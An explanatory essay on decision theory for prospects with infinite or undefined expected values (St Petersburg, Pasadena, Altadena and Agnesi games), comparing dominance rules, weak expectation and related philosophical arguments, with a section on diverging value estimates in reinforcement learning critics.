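# What an agent should do when its own value estimates are undefined or diverge

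## When an expected value does not exist

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/2, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5. The usual advice to an agent is to choose the option with the highest expected value, and much of economics and machine learning relies on that advice. It assumes that every option has an expected value, but some don't, even though all their possible payoffs are finite. Theorists disagree about what a rational agent should do in those cases. Engineers who build learning systems face a superficially similar problem, in which an option has a finite value but the system's estimate of it grows without limit.

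A prospect is an option described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. The oldest troublesome prospect is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads and the player receives 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a version with dice in a letter of 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that the name comes from the journal in which his cousin Daniel wrote about the problem in 1738. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds (1/2ⁿ) · 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. An agent who maximises expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the player has a 3/4 chance of winning 4 or less.

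Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramér replied that extra money matters less the more of it one has. This resolves the original game, which pays in money. But if the payoffs are instead amounts of whatever the agent ultimately cares about, the expected value is infinite again (unless value itself has a ceiling, which is a separate dispute). Payoffs from here on are in units of this value.

The philosopher Mark Colyvan introduced the Petrograd game in 2008. It pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game for every outcome, and its expected value is also infinite.

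### Why the order of adding matters

Adding infinitely many numbers in a different order can change their total, which never happens with finitely many. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, state that the total is the same in every order if and only if the positive terms alone, or the negative terms alone, have a finite sum. For example, if the gains are 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which sum to 4/3, and the losses are 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which sum to 2/3, the total is 2/3 in every order. If the gains have an infinite sum and the losses a finite one, as in St Petersburg, the total is infinite in every order. If both sums are infinite, the total depends on the order, so the prospect's expected value is undefined.

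Harris Nover and Alan Hájek built a game of this last kind in their 2004 paper "Vexing Expectations". The Pasadena game uses the same coin but pays (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n. Heads on the first toss wins 2, on the second costs 2, on the third wins 8/3, on the fourth costs 4, and so on. Weighting each payoff by its probability leaves the terms 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … The gains 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grow past every bound, and so do the losses 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …

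Suppose one adds the terms by toss number. The running total goes 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78, and closes in on ln 2, about 0.69. Now add two gains, then one loss, then two more gains, and keep going:

(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + …

The running totals after the first three brackets are 0.83, 0.93 and 0.96, and the sum converges to 1.5 ln 2, about 1.04. Both sums use every term exactly once.

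The extra 0.35 comes from postponing losses. After m brackets, the second sum has used 2m gains but only m losses, and because there are infinitely many losses, it can keep postponing them forever. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is close to ln k plus a constant, one can show that repeatedly taking p gains and then q losses gives a total of ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q). Two gains to one loss gives 1.5 ln 2, and one gain to two losses gives ½ ln 2, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By the Riemann rearrangement theorem, the same terms can be ordered to reach any total. One order that reaches 100 adds gains until the total passes 100, then adds losses until it drops below 100, and repeats. This works because neither the gains nor the losses run out, and the overshoots shrink to zero as the terms do.

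Nover and Hájek anticipated that a defender of expected value might declare the game worth ln 2 because toss order looks like the natural order. They imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The player still faces the same game, they argue, since "we have merely changed the order in which the conditions are presented." A value that depends on the order of the cards would therefore depend on something that is not part of the game.

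Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, disagrees, arguing that standard decision theory is sensitive to the order of outcomes and should be. This is somewhat plausible when a coin produces the outcomes, since tosses happen one after another. But a dart thrown at a line can replace the coin. It lands in one half of the line with probability 1/2, in a further quarter with probability 1/4, and so on. If the Pasadena payoffs are assigned to those stretches, every payoff keeps its probability, but no outcome comes before any other. Anyone who wants to keep ln 2 as the value of the coin game must then either value the dart game differently or justify ln 2 without appealing to tosses.

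The Altadena game, also from Nover and Hájek, pays one unit more than the Pasadena game on every toss. The Agnesi game has a continuous range of payoffs instead of a list. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, gives the probability density of a payoff v as 1/(π(1 + v²)), a bell-like curve centred on zero that statisticians call the Cauchy distribution. The game is named after Maria Agnesi, an eighteenth-century Italian mathematician whom people now remember mainly for the curve, as Alexander (2012) remarks in *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi*.

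The Cauchy distribution, whose density is the Agnesi curve, has no expected value even though it is symmetric about zero. The gains up to a cut-off b contribute ln(1 + b²)/(2π), which grows without limit as b increases, and the losses grow the same way on the other side. The total therefore depends on how the two cut-offs move outward. If they stay equally far from zero, the gains and losses cancel and the total is zero. If the upper cut-off is always twice as far out as the lower, the total approaches (ln 2)/π, about 0.22. The Pasadena game has a similar problem, since its total depends on the order in which the terms are added.

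### Value in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by letting it act in an environment step by step and giving it a number, the reward, after each action. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

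return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says discounting serves two purposes. It favours early rewards, so with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. It also keeps the return finite even if the agent acts forever, provided the rewards are bounded. The value function is the expected return from a given state, and Q is the expected return from a given state and next action. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q follows the ordinary advice to maximise expected value.

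If no reward exceeds some positive number R and the discount factor γ is below 1, the return is at most S = R + γR + γ²R + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = R, and S = R/(1 − γ). A true value is an average of returns, so it can't exceed S either. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value exceeds 1/0.01 = 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) applied this bound to Atari games with rewards clipped to lie between −1 and 1, where every true value must lie between −100 and 100.

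*Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) states the bound in a form that also covers tasks that can end early. The upper bound is the larger of the best possible single-step reward and that reward divided by (1 − γ). If the best possible reward is −1, for example, the highest possible value is also −1, from a run that stops after one step.

If rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1, the gains and the losses each have a finite sum, so the expected value exists and does not depend on the order in which the terms are added. A return can have an infinite expected value, as in the St Petersburg game, or an undefined one, as in the Pasadena game, only if rewards are unbounded or γ is not below 1.

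In most large tasks nobody knows the true Q, so a network called the critic learns to estimate it. The critic usually learns by bootstrapping. After each step, training moves its estimate towards a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. The critic can therefore learn without waiting for the whole return, but its errors can feed back into its own targets.

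### Infinite, undefined, or badly estimated

An agent can therefore lack a usable value for different reasons. The true value may be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, or undefined, as in the Pasadena game, where there is no true value for an estimate to approach. Or the true value may be finite while the learned estimate diverges. van Hasselt and colleagues reproduce a small textbook example in which every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, yet the estimate grows without limit. More recently, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs on simulated robots in which some critics' estimates rose to the order of 100,000 before a safeguard halted training.

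Diverging estimates and infinite or undefined values call for different remedies. A diverging estimate is a mistake about a number that exists, and better training could correct it. In the Atari experiments, an estimate of a million is wrong because the true value can't exceed 100. When the value itself is infinite or undefined, there may be no mistake to correct. An agent with perfect information and unlimited time to calculate would still lack a rule for choosing. These conditions can look alike, because the average winnings over many St Petersburg plays also tend to climb as the plays accumulate. A chart of that average wouldn't by itself show whether the learner or the game was responsible.

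### Six choices

For prospects whose true value is infinite or undefined, six choices bring out the differences between decision rules.

| Case | Choice | Expected values | Ranking by expected value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | St Petersburg or a fixed sum | infinite; finite | St Petersburg, however large the sum |
| B | Petrograd or St Petersburg, same coin | both infinite | a tie |
| C | Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | both undefined | none |
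| D | Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | both undefined | none |
| E | Pasadena or nothing | undefined; zero | none |
| F | Agnesi or nothing | undefined; zero | none |

In cases B and C, the same coin tosses settle both games, so a player who picks Petrograd or Altadena ends up exactly one unit better off however the coin lands. In case D, each game has its own coin, so Pasadena may well pay more than Altadena, and the argument for Altadena has to rest on the probabilities. Cases E and F test whether a rule can compare a game of this kind with a sure payoff of zero.

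Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) sets out what standard theory implies in choices like these. If the options are St Petersburg, the same game with one unit added, and a sure 100, the theory forbids the sure 100 and permits either game, since both games have infinite expected value. If the options are Pasadena, Altadena and a sure 100, it permits all three, since Pasadena and Altadena have no expected value. Wilkinson puts the second result more starkly: by expected value alone, Pasadena is not better than, worse than or equal to anything, even itself. Whether we say the theory permits both games or fails to rank them makes little difference to the agent in case C, who may still take Pasadena and give up a unit for certain.

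The tie in case B is disputable. Vallentyne and Lauwers hold that an infinite value shows only that an option is better than every option of finite value, not how it compares with other infinite options. That reading seems more sensible, but it gives the agent no answer where the tie gave a wrong one. Accepting the tie also means accepting many others. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that playing St Petersburg for certain, having a one-half chance of playing it, and playing a version with every payoff doubled all have the same infinite expected value.

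Nover and Hájek considered decision theory's silence about the Pasadena game a serious problem, but not everyone agreed. Baker thought "silent" was the wrong word for a theory that gives several conflicting verdicts, one for each order of adding the terms. Colyvan (2006) argued that the question of whether to play the game is ill-posed. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) replied that the question is a proper one, and that current axioms leave the answer indeterminate but further axioms might settle it.

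Colyvan's position is easy to accept if we consider only case E, since few people have a firm view about whether Pasadena is worth playing. It is much harder to accept in case C, where the right answer is obvious and the theory still fails to give it. The mathematician Terrence Fine then showed that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg, including values that put Pasadena above the other two. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, took this as a reductio of the standard theory and called for new axioms. At a minimum, such an axiom should forbid an agent to prefer Pasadena to Altadena when the same coin decides both.

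## Choosing by dominance

An agent can see that Altadena is the right choice in case C without knowing what either game is worth, because Altadena statewise dominates the other game. One option statewise dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in some state, where a state specifies the result of every toss of every coin. The dominance rule forbids choosing a dominated option.

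Statewise dominance fails to rank some options that are easy to compare. Tarsney imagines two tickets for a toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays 1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays 2 on tails, and otherwise they pay nothing. The Tails ticket is plainly better, but it pays less if the coin lands heads, so it doesn't statewise dominate. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some level it is more likely. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket because both have a 1/2 chance of paying at least 1, but only the Tails ticket can pay 2.

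The argument from statewise to stochastic dominance assumes that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, not which states they occur in. Suppose the Tails ticket paid its 2 on heads instead. If that change doesn't affect the ticket's value, the Tails ticket is better than the Heads ticket by statewise dominance, because the altered ticket pays more than the Heads ticket on heads and the same on tails. The same argument works for any stochastically dominant option, once one divides the states finely enough into equally likely pieces and rearranges them.

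### The six cases

Statewise dominance picks Petrograd in case B and Altadena in case C. It does not rank the games in case D, where each game has its own coin, because either game can pay more than the other. For example, if Altadena's coin first lands heads on toss 2 and Pasadena's on toss 1, Altadena costs the player 1 and Pasadena pays 2.

Stochastic dominance does settle case D. Altadena's chance of paying at least x equals Pasadena's chance of paying at least x − 1, so it is never lower than Pasadena's chance of paying at least x. The gap can be large. Altadena pays at least 3 whenever the first heads comes on an odd toss, which has probability 2/3. Pasadena pays at least 3 only if the first heads comes on toss 5, 7, 9 and so on, which has probability 1/24.

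In case A, dominance settles the choice only if the fixed sum is 2 or less. The St Petersburg gamble never pays less than 2, so it dominates any such sum. Against a sure 100, the gamble has a 63/64 chance of paying less and a 1/64 chance of paying more, so neither option dominates. The same is true for every fixed sum above 2.

Neither rule ranks the options in cases E and F. The Pasadena game wins at least 2 with probability 2/3 and loses at least 2 with probability 1/3. Doing nothing always yields 0, so it is more likely than Pasadena to yield at least 0 but less likely to yield at least 2. The Agnesi game is as likely to lose as to win, and comparing it with doing nothing fails for the same reason.

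| Case | Statewise dominance | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A | St Petersburg for sums up to 2, silent above | the same |
| B | Petrograd | Petrograd |
| C | Altadena | Altadena |
| D | silent | Altadena |
| E | silent | silent |
| F | silent | silent |

These verdicts are about as secure as anything in decision theory. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice, in philosophy or economics, that permits choosing a stochastically dominated option. Prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, originally allowed such choices, and a revised version replaced it largely for that reason. When expected values are finite, the dominant option always has the higher expected value, so the two criteria cannot conflict.

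### Several rules side by side

In his 2006 reply to the Pasadena problem, Colyvan proposed that agents should have more than one decision rule and use dominance reasoning to supplement expected value. Such an agent takes Altadena in case C and accepts having no answer in case E.

Hájek and Nover were more sympathetic to the idea of using more than one rule than to his claim that the Pasadena question is ill-posed. They thought there might be many more than two rules, and suggested that later work should try to unify them.

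A plain list of rules must also state that dominance takes priority over expected value. In case B, if two infinite values count as a tie, expected value permits St Petersburg while dominance forbids it. That priority is easy to add, but near misses are harder to handle. Consider a variant of Altadena that uses Pasadena's coin and pays one unit more than Pasadena, except that it pays one unit less if the first heads comes on toss 30, which has a chance of about one in a billion. Statewise dominance no longer applies. Neither does stochastic dominance, because the variant is slightly less likely to keep the player's loss no larger than Pasadena's loss on toss 30. Hardly anyone would switch to Pasadena for that reason, but an agent whose only rules are expected value and dominance has no reason to prefer the variant.

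### Uncertainty about everything else

Taken alone, stochastic dominance is also very permissive about ordinary gambles. It allows an agent to prefer a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney argues that it becomes much stricter once we also count the background payoff, which is the value of everything the agent ends up with that the choice doesn't affect. For someone choosing a retirement fund who cares about total wealth at 65, the background payoff is the value of their other assets at that age.

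An agent can do nothing or take a gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving two lives and a 1/2 chance of causing one death. Without a background payoff, neither option dominates. With an uncertain background payoff added to both options, the gamble can change whether the total reaches a given level x. It raises the total to x or above if it succeeds and the background is within 2 units below x. It lowers the total below x if it fails and the background is within 1 unit above x. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching x whenever the background is more likely to fall in the two-unit range below x than in the one-unit range above it. If this holds for every x, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing. It holds when the background is spread out smoothly enough, because the range below x is twice as wide.

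In a numerical example, Tarsney uses a background distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with 95% of the probability between −500 and 500 lives. A gamble loses 1 life with probability 1/2, saves 2 with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523, so the two rules almost agree. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of 2, its expected value would be positive if p is above 0.00025, but it would dominate doing nothing only if p is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high.

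The gap comes from the shape of the background. Below zero, the density shrinks by a constant proportion with each unit further down, so the total probability below a point x is only about 167 times the density at x. A prize of 2,000 therefore helps hardly more than a prize of 1,000. Tarsney proves general versions of both effects. As the background spreads out, stochastic dominance gets closer to ranking ordinary gambles by expected value. If the background is held fixed, however, an advantage that rests on ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes eventually stops producing dominance.

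The argument requires the background payoff to be independent of the choice and of how the option turns out, and to add to the option's own payoff. The tails of the background distribution must not fall faster than exponentially, which rules out the normal distribution, and its spread must be large compared with what is at stake. Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world easily meets these conditions, since nobody knows how many beings the universe contains. Even a small credence in a heavy-tailed distribution gives the agent's overall uncertainty a heavy tail, because far from the centre the heaviest tail outweighs the rest.

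Choosing by dominance can make the right choice in a local emergency depend on one's uncertainty about distant galaxies, which may seem odd. Tarsney replies with a thought experiment about the only sentient being in a universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 0.1 chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a box is about to add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 years. The original reason for choosing the certain option, that it guaranteed 100 years, no longer applies. This is convincing for someone who will live through all the years in the total, but the argument doesn't apply to an agent who cares only about the outcome of the emergency itself, because that agent has no such total to consider.

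Background uncertainty never removes an existing dominance relation, so the verdicts in cases B, C and D still hold. In case A, it requires the agent to prefer St Petersburg to any sum below a threshold, though the agent may refuse to pay more. That threshold is above 2 and rises as the background spreads out. Tarsney doesn't work out what happens to Pasadena in case E.

In case F, a symmetric background can't make either option dominate the other. The Agnesi payoff is symmetric about zero, so adding it leaves the total symmetric about the same centre. If it raises the chance of reaching a level above the centre, it lowers the chance of reaching the matching level below by the same amount. If the background follows a Cauchy distribution, even ordinary gambles have no expected value once it is added, and stochastic dominance may be the only one of the two rules that can still rank options.

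### Dominance over infinite mixtures

So far dominance has compared payoffs. A natural extension compares lotteries whose prizes are themselves lottery tickets. If someone replaces every ticket in a draw with a better one and leaves the chances of drawing them alone, the draw as a whole ought to improve. For finitely many tickets this is close to the standard axioms of expected utility theory. For infinitely many it leads to a contradiction, and the proof takes only a few lines. It needs the following premises:

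- **Ever better outcomes.** There is an endless series of outcomes, each so much better than the one before that a 1/2 chance of the next, and otherwise nothing, beats having the present one for certain.
- **Dominance over infinite mixtures.** Replacing every ticket in an infinite draw with a better ticket makes the draw better.
- **No option is better than itself.**

If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, a 1/2 chance of 3 is better than a sure 1, a 1/2 chance of 9 is better than a sure 3, and so on. In a lottery where each ticket gives a sure payoff, replacing each payoff with a 1/2 chance of the next higher one therefore improves every ticket.

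| Chance of drawing the ticket | Original ticket | Better ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 for certain | 1/2 chance of 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 for certain | 1/2 chance of 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 for certain | 1/2 chance of 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 for certain | 1/2 chance of 27 |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the draw with the better tickets is better than the original draw. In the new draw, the chance of getting 1 is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, the chance of getting 3 is 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8, the chance of getting 9 is 1/16, and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of getting nothing. These are the same probabilities as in the original draw, so dominance implies that the lottery is better than itself. The argument doesn't use expected values or infinite numbers, or assume that the agent can compare every pair of options.

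When a gamble has losses as well as gains, a weaker kind of dominance is enough for a contradiction. This premise says only that a draw is better than nothing if every ticket in it is better than nothing, and worse than nothing if every ticket is worse. It makes Pasadena both better and worse than nothing, at least for an agent who ranks finite gambles by expected value. Pairing the outcomes by toss number (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on) gives contributions to expected value of 1 − 1/2, 1/3 − 1/4, 1/5 − 1/6 and so on. These are all positive, so Pasadena is better than nothing. But toss 1 can instead be grouped with tosses 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8, or about −0.04. Grouping toss 3 with tosses 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 again gives about −0.04. The remaining losses always have an infinite sum, so every group can be made negative, and Pasadena is worse than nothing.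 An agent who adopts this premise to get a verdict in case E therefore reaches both conclusions.

Almost everyone keeps the third premise. Someone who drops the first can put a ceiling on value, but must then care less and less about further improvements as outcomes approach it. Others accept that outcomes can get better without limit but deny that an agent ever faces such a draw, because they think the probabilities of huge payoffs always fall fast enough to keep expected values finite. That is a strong claim about the agent's beliefs. It means the agent can't assign even a one-in-a-trillion chance to being offered a St Petersburg game, since a trillionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite.

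The remaining choice is to give up dominance over infinite mixtures and keep stochastic dominance. This is consistent, since a lottery can't be more likely than itself to reach any payoff level. On its own, stochastic dominance doesn't imply that a 1/2 chance of 3 beats a sure 1. With enough background uncertainty it does, but comparisons later in the series still fail because their prizes are too large relative to that uncertainty. Without dominance over infinite mixtures, the agent can no longer infer "better" from "better whichever ticket I draw".

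### A game with no fair price

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes an agent, Lin, who values money linearly, ranks finite gambles by expected value and respects dominance between payoffs. She wonders what to bid for a St Petersburg ticket. A version of the game that pays nothing unless heads comes within the first n tosses has an expected value of n. The full game pays at least as much in every state and more in some, so it is worth more than n to her. This holds for every n, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite bid.

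If she offered something worth more than every finite amount of money, such as a priceless painting, she would be offering too much. The game always pays a finite amount, so however the coin lands, she would have done better to keep the painting. By dominance, the painting is therefore worth more than the game. Anything else she might bid is worth no more than some finite sum, which is too little, so no bid matches the value of the game.

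Number systems with many different infinities don't help, because the argument doesn't depend on which numbers measure value. Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio, for example, have built a decision theory on the surreal numbers, which include infinitely many infinite sizes. Russell and Isaacs think their own result counts against using any such theory to represent Lin's preferences. To give the game an infinite value, a theorist would have to deny that a sure outcome with that value is better than a game that always pays less. The alternative is to compare options directly instead of scoring each one separately. Lin can still say that one St Petersburg ticket is a fair trade for another.

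But her preferences get her into trouble there too. Lin holds ticket A. A stranger across town offers her $100 plus ticket B, which is for the same game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs $50, so the swap looks well worth it. When she arrives, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on toss 4, which makes B worth $16. She still values A above any finite sum, including the $116 she would get from the swap, so she refuses and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever B's result, so she could have foreseen the loss before leaving.

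Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one option to another given each possible answer to some question, she must prefer it before learning the answer, even if there are infinitely many answers. Lin prefers ticket B given any result for ticket A, and prefers A given any result for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. The principle is another form of dominance over infinite mixtures, with answers to a question in place of tickets.

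Lin might avoid this trade by foreseeing her change of mind and staying at home, so Russell and Isaacs offer a variation in which the stranger comes to her. He will tell her how her ticket A turned out, then let her exchange it for B if she pays $100. Lin knows that she would accept after hearing any finite result, but she now considers that trade a bad deal. She would therefore pay $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could keep both her ticket and the $50 by meeting the stranger and refusing the trade.

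Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such losses need not be a sign of irrationality. Each choice may be faultless, they said, and the agent suffers only because she can't control her later self. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would equally excuse violations of the ordinary sure-thing principle, which concerns finitely many answers. Most decision theorists accept that principle partly because violating it leads to losses like these. The parallel is good, so anyone who wants to keep the finite principle and drop the infinite one needs to explain why they differ. The parallel applies with less force to an agent guided only by stochastic dominance. Her rule permits the loss but doesn't require it, because neither a sure $116 nor an unplayed St Petersburg ticket dominates the other. After seeing that B pays $16, she may accept the swap or refuse it.

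Russell and Isaacs also consider what follows if the infinite principle is binding. Preferences like Lin's are then irrational, and so is ranking an endless series of outcomes so that each is at least twice as good as the last. This isn't quite the same as a ceiling on value, because a person can satisfy the principle while holding that any chance of a trip to the aquarium outweighs any chance of a trip to the park, which makes the aquarium infinitely better. But the principle also forbids preferences that look sensible. Someone might say that for any probability, however small, there is some number of extra years of life such that they would prefer that chance of those years to a certain dollar. These preferences lead back to the St Petersburg game, yet Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with the person who holds them, and admit that "we're not sure what to think."

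### Equal probabilities, unequal worth

Stochastic dominance assumes that only the probabilities of payoffs matter, so two options with the same payoff probabilities must be equally good. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2009 that this assumption conflicts with unbounded values, given a few further assumptions that look modest.

Three St Petersburg games on a single coin bring out the conflict. Game 1 is the usual game. Game 2 is the same except that heads and tails trade places on the first toss. Game 3 ignores the first toss and starts counting at the second. Each pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. But whichever way the first toss lands, one of games 1 and 2 pays 2, and the other pays twice as much as game 3. So in every state

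game 1 + game 2 = 2 · (game 3) + 2.

For example, if the coin lands heads, tails, heads, then game 1 pays 2, game 2 pays 8 and game 3 pays 4, so both sides equal 10.

Suppose an agent holds two tickets for game 3. If the three games are equally good, exchanging one ticket for game 1 should leave the agent no better or worse off, and so should exchanging the other for game 2. But after both exchanges the agent has 2 units more in every state, which statewise dominance counts as an improvement.

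At least one of the conflicting principles has to be rejected, and it is unlikely to be statewise dominance. Tarsney, responding to a version of the case from Lauwers and Vallentyne, keeps stochastic dominance and denies that the value of a combination of options with infinite expectations must match what its parts suggest. The average of games 1 and 2 has the same payoff probabilities as Petrograd, and he finds it quite plausible that mixing two St Petersburg games yields something better than either. The drawback is that exchanging one ticket for an equally good one may be an improvement or a loss depending on what else the agent holds, so the agent can't evaluate each ticket separately. The philosopher Christopher Meacham instead takes the argument to count against the assumption that every two options are comparable. Russell and Isaacs avoid the conflict because they have already excluded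 the unbounded values it requires.

The other response is to reject the assumption that options are equally good if they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Statewise dominance still recommends Petrograd in case B and Altadena in case C, because the same coin decides both games. But in case D separate coins decide the games, and the argument for Altadena relied on the assumption to compare them. An agent who rejects it needs another reason to choose Altadena in that case.

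## Weak expectation and principal value

Long runs of play offer another reason to choose Altadena in case D. Sprenger and Heesen plot simulated runs of both games in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*. The average payoff usually lies near 0.69 for Pasadena and near 1.69 for Altadena. The Pasadena figure is ln 2, the sum of the game's terms in toss order. If long-run averages tend to lie near that sum rather than the sums from other orderings, perhaps the game has a value after all.

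### Two laws of large numbers

Suppose someone plays a game N times, with new tosses each time, and call the average payoff A. If the game has a finite expected value v, two theorems connect v with A:

- Strong law of large numbers: P(A → v as N → ∞) = 1.
- Weak law of large numbers: for every margin e > 0, P(|A − v| < e) → 1 as N → ∞.

Under the strong law, the average in almost any endless run eventually comes within e of v and stays there. Under the weak law, the probability that the average is within e of v after N plays approaches 1 as N grows. The average can still move outside that range later, provided this becomes rare enough.

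Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that a finite number can serve as v in the strong law only if it is the game's expected value, so Pasadena has no such number. The weak law's condition is easier to meet, and Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, showed that Pasadena meets it with v = ln 2. Easwaran tentatively suggested that an agent should value a single play at that number, the game's weak expectation. A player who pays 0.70 per play will very probably be behind after enough plays, and one who pays 0.68 will very probably be ahead. Fine's result had left Pasadena's value open, and Easwaran proposed that the long-run payout of repeated plays narrows the choice.

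### Why Pasadena gets ln 2

By a standard theorem that Vallentyne and Lauwers quote, a game with payoff X has a finite weak expectation v if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Tail condition: x · P(|X| > x) → 0 as x → ∞.
- Truncation condition: E(Xₙ) → v as n → ∞, where Xₙ is the same game with every payoff larger than n in size replaced by zero.

Pasadena satisfies the tail condition. Its payoff on toss n has size 2ⁿ/n, which never shrinks as n increases. If x lies between the sizes for tosses n and n + 1, the payoff's size exceeds x only if the first n tosses all land tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Since x is below 2ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), the product x · P(|X| > x) is below 2/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n increases.

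Removing the large payoffs removes the late tosses, so each truncated expectation is a partial sum of the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …. These partial sums approach ln 2, so the truncation condition holds.

This partly answers Nover and Hájek's point about the dropped cards. The theorem adds payoffs in order of size, which doesn't depend on the order of the cards. It also gives the dart version of the game the same value, since the darts have the same payoffs and probabilities as the coin. Altadena's weak expectation is 1 + ln 2, whether or not it shares a coin with Pasadena. Weak expectation can also rank the variant of Altadena that dominance couldn't, which pays one unit less than Pasadena on toss 30. The variant's weak expectation is higher than Pasadena's by 1 − 2/2³⁰, which is almost 1.

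However, the average payoff does not settle at ln 2 as play continues. The chance that the Nth play wins or loses more than N is roughly 1/(N log₂ N). These chances sum to infinity, so with probability 1 such plays never stop occurring, and each one moves the average by more than 1. Easwaran proved that the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. Someone who pays 0.68 per play will therefore fall behind again and again, however long they have been playing. If the Pasadena game had an expected value of ln 2, they would eventually get ahead and stay ahead.

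Convergence is also very slow. In a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that at least one payoff exceeds a million in absolute value, which is enough to shift the average by more than 1. In a trillion plays, the chance that at least one exceeds a trillion is still about 3%.

Small changes to the payoffs matter too. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a version in which every gain is 1% larger. The extra gains add 0.01 · (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) to the truncated expectations, and that sum is infinite. They say such a game has an infinite weak expectation, meaning that as the number of plays grows, the average payoff becomes ever more likely to exceed any given number. Making the gains 1% larger therefore raises the value from 0.69 to infinity, and making the losses 1% larger instead lowers it to minus infinity. But the truncated expectation must include about 10⁸⁶ tosses before the extra gains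 add 1 to it, so no feasible series of plays would reveal the difference.

### Games with no finite weak expectation

The St Petersburg game fails the tail condition, because x · P(X > x) always lies between 1 and 2. Its average payoff grows with the number of plays. In 1,024 plays, about 512 end on toss 1 and pay 2, about 256 end on toss 2 and pay 4, and so on. For each of the first ten tosses, the plays that end on it pay about 1,024 in total, so the average is about 10 per play. For N plays, the average is close to log₂ N, or about 20 for a million plays. To set a fair price per play, a player would need to know in advance how many times they were going to play.

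The more times the St Petersburg game is played, the more likely its average payoff is to exceed any given number, so the game has an infinite weak expectation in Vallentyne and Lauwers's sense. An agent who accepts infinite values will therefore prefer the game to any fixed sum, as it would if it used ordinary expected value.

The Agnesi game has no weak expectation, finite or infinite. As x grows, x · P(|X| > x) approaches 2/π, about 0.64, instead of zero. The average of N independent plays has the same distribution as a single play, because the sum of the payoffs follows the same curve stretched to N times the width, and dividing by N shrinks it back. Even the average of a million plays has a 1/2 chance of being more than 1 away from zero.

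In *Making Do Without Expectations*, Bartha (2016) proved that some games resembling the Pasadena game have no weak expectation, even though their tails are not very heavy. He then developed a theory that compares such games with each other instead of valuing each one. Vallentyne and Lauwers give a simple example that keeps the sizes of the Pasadena payoffs but chooses the signs so that the truncated expectations rise and fall between 0 and 1 forever. This game meets the tail condition but has no weak expectation, though it seems natural to think, as they do, that it is worth something between 0 and 1.

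### From many plays to one

Easwaran draws a conclusion about a single play from facts about many plays. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, and that agents shouldn't rely on it without further information.

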